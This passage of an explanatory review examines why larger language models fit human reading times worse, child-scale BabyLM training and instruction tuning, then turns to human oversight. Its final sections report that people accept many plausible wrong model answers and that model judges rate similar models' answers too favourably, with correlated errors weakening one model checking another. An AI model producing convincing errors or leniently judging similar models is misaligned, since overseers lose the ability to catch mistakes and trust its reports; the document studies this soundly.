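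Oh and Schuler published a way to correct model probabilities in 2024, as did Pimentel and Meister. Riccio and Maturo found that using corrected probabilities reduced the benefit of resolution depth by about a quarter. They did not report whether the correction changes the effect of model size.

The leading space is unlikely to be the main cause of inverse scaling. Models in the same family generally split words the same way, and the fit of a single Pythia model rises and falls during training while its tokens stay the same. The decline also appears in Chinese, which is written without spaces. The correction could still change how steep the decline is, because models may become more certain about where words end as they improve.

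### The shape of the link

The regressions usually assume that each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If the true relation were curved, a straight line might misrepresent large models more than small ones, because large models' surprisals are lower. But when Shain and colleagues used regressions that can fit curves, the smallest GPT-2 still predicted reading times better than GPT-3.

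Changing the curve that relates surprisal to reading time can correct the scale of a model's surprisals, but it can't separate words that have the same surprisal. Suppose a name slows readers by 30 milliseconds and a verb by 12. A small model assigns them 10 and 4 bits, so a line at 3 milliseconds per bit fits both. A large model assigns both words 4 bits, so any curve must predict the same slowdown for them.

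### What does a poor fit test?

If researchers can keep changing the layer, the temperature or the curve until a model's predictions match reading times, the match provides little evidence for surprisal theory. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that the theory, taken alone, can't be falsified, because for any pattern of reading difficulty, some set of probabilities has surprisals that match it.

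The proof shows how to build these probabilities. Each possible next word gets the value 2^(−d/a), where d is the word's extra reading time and a is the assumed time per bit. Dividing these values by their sum over all possible words turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose only three words can follow "The cat sat on the", and readers slow down by 3 milliseconds on "mat" and 6 on "floor" or "roof". At 3 milliseconds per bit, the recipe gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with surprisals of 1, 2 and 2 bits that predict the slowdowns exactly. If readers were fastest on "roof", the recipe would make "roof" the most probable word. When the values the recipe gives don't add up to one, dividing them by their sum shifts every surprisal in that context by the same amount, and the baseline absorbs the shift. The recipe works for whole texts as long as the effort of finishing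 a sentence has an upper limit.

Cotterell regards the model that Yoshida and colleagues trained on garden-path reading times as a practical version of this recipe. Cotterell compares such refitting to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit and never found. A similar proposal had led to the discovery of Neptune. An adjustment should be judged by whether it predicts something new. Liu and colleagues' temperatures do fairly well by this standard, since similar values worked on all three datasets, but the role of split words makes them hard to interpret.

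According to Cotterell, researchers could test surprisal theory in practice because they assumed, usually without saying so, that the relevant probabilities are those of the process that produced the training text. If so, the true probabilities of text should predict reading times best, and models should fit reading times better as their probabilities approach the true ones. In the English studies, the fit improved and then worsened, which contradicts this prediction.

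When a strong predictor fits reading times poorly, either reading effort doesn't follow surprisal, or readers don't expect words in proportion to how often they occur in similar contexts in text, or both. Cotterell challenges the assumption about text, but the garden-path results suggest that surprisal doesn't fully explain reading effort either.

Cotterell acknowledges that the inference has gaps. It requires that the strongest models come close to the true probabilities of text, not just to the best approximation their design allows. It also depends on the kind of text, since web pages and newspapers differ from everyday conversation, and a model that perfectly captured conversation might fit readers better. Results from inner layers do not support the assumption, because those layers model text no better than the final layer does.

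One reply is that readers predict as well as their limited memory and attention allow. Cotterell accepts this, provided that researchers specify the limits without using the reading times they want to explain. Otherwise they could attribute any mismatch to some limit after the fact. Cutting GPT-2's context to whatever length best fits the reading times does not meet this condition. Hahn and colleagues' 2022 model of forgetting comes closer. They derived which words a reader should retain from a fixed memory budget and confirmed the model's predictions in three experiments. But the model's probabilities still came from GPT-2, whose training has no such independent justification.

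The charge of tautology is also weaker when one set of probabilities must explain several kinds of data. Cotterell notes that surprisal theory assumes all readers share one set of probabilities, which researchers can test. They could also require probabilities fitted to self-paced reading to predict Maze times on the same text. Kuribayashi and colleagues' results suggest this would be hard to achieve, since a model's early layers fit one task and its late layers fit the other. Either people form different expectations in the two tasks, or at least one task measures something besides expectation.

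## Do stronger models generalize less like people?

Stronger models do not necessarily generalize less like people, even though their surprisals fit English reading times less well. A model matches human effort if its surprisals rise and fall with the time readers spend on each word, and it generalizes like people if it extends what it has learned to new cases as they do. A model can stop matching human effort and still generalize like people, and in studies of small models the two often change separately.

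### Effort and generalization

Invented words offer a simple test of generalization. People have never heard the verb "veed", so to form its past tense they have to extend a pattern from other verbs, and may say "veeded", "ved" or "vode". If a model gives these forms probabilities that match how often people choose them, it generalizes like people in this case, even if its surprisals predict reading times poorly.

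A language model can follow a rule of English and still greatly underestimate how much breaking it slows people down. In *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*, Wilcox tests subject-verb agreement by comparing "The authors that liked the senator are kind" with a version that has "is" instead of "are". In the Maze task, people slowed down sharply at the wrong verb. Language model surprisal predicted a slowdown of only 12 milliseconds, about a tenth of the real one. But "is" is shorter and more common than "are", so it would normally be read faster, and even this small predicted slowdown implies that the model gave the ungrammatical verb a lower probability.

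Linguists draw a related distinction between competence, a speaker's idealized knowledge of grammar, and performance, the use of that knowledge under everyday limits. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an argument by Dupre that if the two differ greatly, a model trained to mimic performance may reveal little about competence. Reading times reflect performance. Grammar tests are meant to measure competence, but people's answers are also affected by inattention and fatigue.

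Two results described earlier support the separation. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* found no clear relation between syntax scores and fit to reading times among models with similar perplexity. The forgetful models that Thamma and Heilbron trained did better on grammar but fit reading times worse. They improved mainly on subject-verb agreement, matching pronouns to nouns, and choosing objects that a verb allows, and they did not get significantly worse in any of the 12 areas of grammar tested.

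### Why training favours the exact word

Training rewards a model only for the probability it gives the exact next token. In the sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, where the next word is "Tupelo", moving probability from "banana" to "Memphis" does not reduce the model's penalty, although "Memphis" is a much more sensible guess. People's expectations are broader. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that readers process a word more easily when it shares some meaning with what they expected, even if the word itself was unpredictable.

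Suppose a reader knows only that the next word is a city and considers 32 cities equally likely. "Tupelo" then has a probability of 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits. A large model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 7/8 and divides the remaining 1/8 among the other 31 cities, so its surprisal is about 0.2 bits. Both have learned that only a city can come next. But if each bit of surprisal adds 2 to 4 milliseconds of reading time, the model predicts a reading time 10 to 19 milliseconds shorter than the reader's.

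The training penalty does not always favour such sharp predictions. When similar contexts continue in different ways, a model gets the lowest average penalty by matching the proportions in the text. So a model that has not learned where Presley was born does best by spreading its probability over cities. Predictions become sharper as the model learns facts or clues that identify the exact word, and it can use them without unlearning the general pattern.

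Oh and Linzen suggest that models spread their probability over related words less than people do. This is still a hypothesis, and the cloze results partly contradict it. Jacobs and Grobol found that models give too little probability to people's most common answers, so on short, ordinary sentence openings the models spread their probability too widely. The hypothesis may hold mainly where a model has learned a fact or phrase that readers don't know.

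As one remedy, Oh and Linzen propose making the penalty depend on the distance between the vectors of the predicted and actual words. "Memphis" would then incur a smaller penalty than "banana". They also suggest shorter vectors, which would leave a model less room to store details about each city.

### Training on a child's share of words

Mainstream models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children do, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The challenge is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division.

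*Bigger is not always better*, a paper by the organizers (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), explains the purpose. Some linguists argue that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language, so they must be born with constraints that guide them. If a model without such constraints learned the same grammar, that could count against this argument, but only if its training text gave it no crucial advantage over a child. Training text of trillions of words may contain thousands of examples of a construction that a child rarely hears, and even linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences.

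About 56 per cent of the words in the organizers' text collection come from transcribed or scripted speech, and around 40 per cent is intended or suitable for children. Researchers submitted 162 models in the first year, and the organizers tested them on grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

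Another test examines which rule a model infers from ambiguous examples. Suppose every sentence labelled "yes" has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also has "the" before "a". A model could learn either rule. Testing it on new sentences where the two rules give different labels shows which one it learned. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. The table gives some of the scores that Wilcox and colleagues report.

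| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Choice of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | about 2 trillion words | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words, more than 450 times | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT, retrained by the organizers | 100 million words, 20 times | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller division | 10 million words, more than 2,000 times | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M, a standard model for comparison | 100 million words, 20 times | 0.75 | 0.13 |

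The winning model matched Llama 2 on grammar with a tiny fraction of the text, and scored within a few percentage points of people. But it went over that text so many times that it processed about 45 billion words. When it was trained with only 20 passes over the text, its grammar score dropped only slightly, but it lost its advantage over Llama 2 on the test of which rules a model prefers. Nobody has given that test to people, so although a high score shows that a model prefers grammatical rules, we can't tell how closely that preference resembles a human one.

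Models with similar grammar scores can still differ in their abilities. Wilcox and colleagues report that BabyLM models often produce repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text, and that they follow instructions poorly. ELC-BERT also fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while a person reading through a sentence doesn't yet have the text that follows. Of the models compared in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the best one trained only to predict the next word scored 0.75 on BLiMP.

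### Where small models fail to generalize

Models trained on human-scale text do worst on some of the constructions that matter most to the debate about how children learn grammar. For example, to turn "The child who is hungry can wait" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause and ask "Can the child who is hungry wait?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary instead would ask "Is the child who hungry can wait?" Both rules work for simple sentences like "The child can wait", so a learner can't tell from those sentences which rule is right.

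Bazin and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yedetore and others in which models trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children failed to follow the correct rule. In a 2026 study by Yang and others, GPT-2 models hardly did better than chance on question formation, and they failed in much the same way after 10 million words of training text as after 50 million. Across all the constructions that study tested, a model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

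Wilcox and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared the BLiMP tests that bear on the debate about children with the rest and found that models did about equally well on both. The later tests focus on rarer constructions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. According to studies cited by Bazin and colleagues, children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Current models trained on the same number of words learn many common patterns of English but do not extend them as reliably as children do.

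Bazin and colleagues also argue that models learn differently from children, on the grounds that the kind of text models train on makes little consistent difference. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia. This is weak evidence, because BLiMP may be insensitive to what the conversations teach, and in Yang's study GPT-2 did better with child-oriented text than with Wikipedia. Children in some societies also learn to talk with little speech addressed to them.

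Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) conclude in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that greater size may improve performance, but that models are still not sensitive to ungrammatical sentences in the way people are. This finding is not evidence that the gap widens as models grow, as it does for reading times.

### Do child-scale models fit reading times better?

Unlike the 2023 challenge, the 2025 challenge tested reading times, and it limited training to ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, followed the models through training and found that grammar scores rose with the amount of text. The models' match with people's past tenses for invented verbs did not change over the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Fit to reading times was not strongly related to the amount of text.

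How closely the models generalized like people also varied from test to test. In one test, people turned invented adjectives into nouns, choosing between forms such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness". The models' agreement with these choices did not clearly improve with training.

The challenge combines such results into a human-likeness score. In the 10-million-word division, the entry that won on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks and 8.4 on human-likeness, while the entry that won on human-likeness scored 53.2 and 31.5. This difference may not reflect a trade-off between ability and resemblance to people, because the second model did especially well on a test of whether models learn words in the same order as children, which measures neither reading effort nor generalization to new words. This test can also rest on very little data. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative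 BabyLM* (2025) reports that its models' scores on the test were based on only one to five words.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the 2026 challenge measures human-likeness only by how well a model fits human reading times and the order in which people learn words. A model could therefore score well without inflecting invented words as people do.

Training on about as much text as a person encounters probably avoids the decline in fit to reading times, but doesn't reach the best fit. Thamma and Heilbron's models fit reading times better when trained on 100 million words than on 10 million, so fit was still improving with more text. Ten passes over 100 million words come to one billion words, which is less than the two billion tokens at which Pythia's fit peaked. Repeated text may not have the same effect as new text, though.

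Limiting the training text might also prevent superhuman recall. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that induction heads, which let a model copy repeated passages, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The fit to reading times starts to fall at about the same point, but many other things in a model change then too. Oh and Linzen say it is not yet known whether training on the BabyLM text solves the problems of superhuman memory.

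### Models trained to follow instructions

To make the assistants that people use, developers usually take a model trained to predict the next word and train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgments of which responses are better. This further training rewards the model for writing what a helpful assistant would write, rather than for predicting the next word of a novel or an editorial.

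Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found that instruction training often worsened models' fit to human reading times. Some prompts asking the models to predict words in particular ways improved the fit, but small models without instruction training still fit better.

Brain recordings gave a different result. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2024) used models' internal vectors to predict brain activity during reading. Instruction training improved the predictions by about 6 per cent on average but did not similarly improve the fit to reading times. A similar contrast between brain recordings and reading times appears as models grow, which Kuribayashi and colleagues call the "behavior–neurophysiology gap".

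Results from the BabyLM challenge are mixed. CLASS-IT, a small model trained on instructions, won the 2025 human-likeness prize in the 100-million-word division with a score of 20.4. The organizers' plain GPT-2 scored 17.1, but several of their other comparison models scored higher than CLASS-IT without instruction training. The models in *Dialogue Is Not Enough* learned from dialogue and then from rewards for good replies. They matched people's reading times much worse than the comparison models did, and their scores for matching people's choices for invented words were near zero or negative. Their starting model was already weak, so the rewards may not be the cause.

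### The comparison with vision

Researchers in image recognition have also asked whether more accurate networks become less humanlike. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) argues that language models and image networks have similar shortcomings as models of people, and that better-performing models do not necessarily process information more like people do.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 image networks with data on which parts of a picture people rely on to recognize an object. As networks became more accurate, they relied less on those parts. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found a similar trend when they compared networks with this region of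 the monkey brain, which is important for recognizing objects.

Fel and colleagues avoided this trade-off by penalizing networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. The networks became both more humanlike and more accurate. In this case at least, the mismatch came from what training rewarded rather than from accuracy itself.

Studies of errors, by contrast, suggest that models trained on more data can generalize more like people. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested people and 52 networks on distorted or unusual images, such as silhouettes and sketches. The networks still made different mistakes from people, but in many cases the mistakes overlapped more when the networks had trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many images. This is closer to a test of generalization,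 because the test images differed from those used in training.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their match with human choices kept improving, while their match with brain activity levelled off. In language, by contrast, larger models match reading behaviour less well but match the N400 brain response better. Whether stronger networks become more like people, in behaviour or in brain activity, therefore depends on the task and the measure.

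### Training on human choices

If ordinary training doesn't produce humanlike behaviour, researchers can train models directly on human behaviour, as Yoshida and colleagues did with garden-path reading times. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict participants' choices in text transcripts of psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks.

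Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the original Llama did. In almost every experiment, it also predicted them better than models psychologists had designed for the task. It still did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or tested a kind of task absent from training. These tests matter most here because a model that had only memorized typical answers to familiar tasks should have failed them.

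Critics doubt that Centaur succeeds because it understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well, although a person who received the new instructions would have behaved differently. A participant's earlier choices may contain enough clues to predict the next one without any knowledge of the task.

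Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In the usual test, Centaur predicts each choice after receiving the participant's real choices up to that point. When it has to produce a whole session by itself, its behaviour differs systematically from that of people. For example, if someone usually repeats their previous choice, a model that copies the last choice will predict that person well one step at a time, but on its own it will repeat its first choice forever.

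Training on human data can therefore make a model's predictions much more humanlike, and some of that improvement extends to new tasks. But the model may still respond differently from people when the instructions change. Accurately predicting one choice at a time can hide this failure, just as a good average fit to reading times can hide large errors on garden-path sentences.

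## What does the divergence imply for human oversight of model outputs?

The divergence found in reading-time studies is not in itself evidence that human oversight fails, because those studies did not test how people check a model's outputs and decide when to rely on them. Other studies show more directly that people misjudge where models will succeed, accept many wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Most of these studies tested models that are now old, but newer models still fail on some questions that people find easy.

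### From surprise to missed errors

Reading times indicate that large models predict some words that readers do not expect. People notice errors partly through surprise, so they may doubt correct outputs that surprise them and accept wrong ones that don't.

Suppose a model states where Elvis Presley was born. A reader who associates him with Memphis will find the correct answer, "Tupelo", more surprising than the wrong answer, "Memphis". If the reader checks only surprising answers, they will accept "Memphis" without checking it and question "Tupelo".

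The evidence for the first step comes from people who were reading stories and articles by human writers, not looking for a model's mistakes. A statement with low surprisal can also be false, since a model can assign a high probability to a common misconception.

Reading times reflect reader expectation, or how probable a person finds the next word. Oversight depends more on user expectation, which is what a person believes a model will get right or wrong. The two can differ, since someone who can't predict "Tupelo" may still be confident that a model knows Presley's birthplace. People may also doubt that a model can add 3,913 and 92, even when they know the answer is 4,005.

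The second step is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. The closest evidence is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they switched to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 per cent. People do compare a model's answer with their own, but disagreeing with an answer after working through a puzzle is different from being surprised by a word.

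When people have no answer of their own, they may rely on other cues. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations can keep human evaluators from noticing factual errors. A person could therefore accept even a surprising falsehood if it is well written.

People can also distrust good outputs without finding them surprising. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. So the argument's conclusion can be true for reasons unrelated to reading times.

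### How people generalize from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) directly measured users' expectations. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

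The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict its performance on others. The function, b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′. A correct answer in college physics may convince someone that a model can do elementary mathematics without changing their view of its knowledge of Japanese literature. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's predictions about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs where it was likely to.

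A more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it if its strengths don't match what people expect. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 40 arithmetic questions and 30 of each kind of calculus. The user knows the weaker model's limits but assumes the stronger one can do all mathematics.

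| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |

The stronger model is at least as good on every question, but 30 per cent of its answers are wrong. If a wrong answer harms the user more than a right one helps, the user is better off with the weaker model.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how people's beliefs change. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models on 500 random pairs of questions. Each prediction received the score

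y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a person should rely on the model when they think it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With α = 99, they should require 99 per cent.

| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
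|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. This is probably because people in the survey judged unnamed models, so their beliefs depended on whether the answer they saw was right. A stronger model gets more of those answers right, which also makes people more confident about the questions it then gets wrong.

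However, the differences at the 99 per cent threshold are tiny. The score there is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 or 0.39 means that they would have given those questions roughly a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer, whichever model they were using. The study is good evidence that people are overconfident in models on questions the models get wrong, but weak evidence that they are more overconfident in stronger models.

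GPT-4 is now an old model, and regular users have seen far more than one answer, but that experience may not be enough to correct their expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after observing that they were not.

Newer models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's past choices let an observer predict its choices in unfamiliar settings, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. But the observer was a statistical model, so people might not notice the same regularities, and it predicted choices rather than mistakes.

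### Errors on questions that seem easy

People often judge whether a model can do a task by how hard it would be for a person. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested how well this works with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Each question had a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it.

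Models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty is a useful guide, but they made some errors at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it had a nearly error-free range only on science. A user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers correctly may trust it with "Add 3913 and 92" and still get a wrong answer.

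Early models often gave no usable answer, which is easy to notice. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers. In a second study, people judged whether outputs were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by redoing the sum or comparing the letters. In the other areas, they accepted wrong answers too often at nearly every level of difficulty. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more errors.

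Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. Their companion document gives dozens of examples of the same problems in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that GPT-5 made no errors on short comprehension puzzles that earlier models had trouble with. When people could not easily reread the puzzle, they did worse than several of the models.

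Even the newest models make mistakes that people find absurd. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best model reached 92.4 per cent. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

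These figures do not show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would seem absurd for such a capable system. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the problem is smaller for text.

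The results show why a quick trial can mislead. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each try, will make at least one mistake in four tries about 11 per cent of the time. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 models as tools for medical assessment, found more extreme inconsistency, with several models flawless on one run and failing completely on another.

The mismatch may arise partly because models' accuracy depends more on their familiarity with a topic than on the difficulty of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia. On the six topics that models found hardest, the speakers' accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance even on beginner questions. A user who tests a model only on topics familiar to it would miss these failures on easy questions.

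Models sometimes fail in the same ways people do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that the same small changes to everyday reasoning problems led both people and 46 openly available models to make mistakes. Both did well when the correct answer was that a bowl of soup gets warmer, for example, but poorly on a similar problem where it gets colder. Such errors may be easier for users to foresee, but they are harder to catch because the person checking the answer is likely to make the same mistake.

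### Do easy errors destroy trust?

If a failure on an easy task surprises people more, it should also reduce their trust more. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people underestimated the reliability of image detectors that had failed on easy-looking pictures.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear effect on use. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

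The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did. So a failure can violate a person's expectations without making them much less willing to use the tool. But the pattern in this experiment was simple, and participants may have learned it quickly.

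### Telling right answers from wrong ones

To oversee a model, people need to know how often it is right and recognize which of its answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognize wrong answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

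The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which participants did not see. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people reading their explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

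Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer as their own final answer 82 per cent of the time. The questions were hard for non-experts, and the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models were right only about 50 to 63 per cent of the time, so the study probably exaggerates how overconfident people are when they use a model for easier questions. The models are also several generations old.

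### Stated confidence

One remedy is to tell users how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked an expert.

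This remedy works only if the model's confidence is informative. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, eight models answered 2 to 13 per cent of the text-only questions correctly, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 73 to 89 percentage points. By May 2026, the gap for four leading models was 38 to 51 points, according to Scale AI figures in Wikipedia's article on the test.

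That improvement may be weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because the four newer models also answered 36 to 46 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that is always 90 per cent confident has an error of 85 points when it is right 5 per cent of the time, but 45 points when it is right 45 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

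A model that is right 75 per cent of the time and always reports 75 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which answers to reject. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence measures typically score 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, on the same scale as before. In its example, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding more than half of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the user would keep at most 37 of the 75 correct ones, along with about two wrong ones.

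### Explanations

An explanation might help people find the mistake in a wrong answer, but it can also make the answer more convincing. Cohen and colleagues found both good and bad results, depending on the task. On visual puzzles, people's accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and did not rise further when they saw an explanation. Their confidence increased only after the explanation.

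In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that exactly 60 per cent of the model's answers were right.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
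| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the first row, people rejected more than a third of the right answers and failed to correct nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones, which is direct evidence for both concerns about oversight. The AI's explanations helped with both problems, and people beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent only when they had them. Logical arguments in words may be easier to check step by step than a description of a visual pattern. Even with explanations, though, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, and each group had only 20 members.

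AI can also help decide which answers need a human judge. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule on existing data that used the AI's answer when its highest probability was well above its second highest, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when people saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. The rule still needs a test with new participants.

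### Using one model to check another

Another model might catch errors that people can't. This works best when the two models fail on different questions. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. Both will be wrong on only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but on 10 per cent if they always fail together, in which case the checker will catch none of the model's errors.

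Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers started from a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, two models that are each 90 per cent accurate should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

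One study tested 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. So as errors become rarer and harder for people to find, a second model may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Models also judged similar models too favourably. In a test of nine models as judges, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than Llama, at 41 per cent compared with 51. For all nine judges, similarity predicted higher ratings even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

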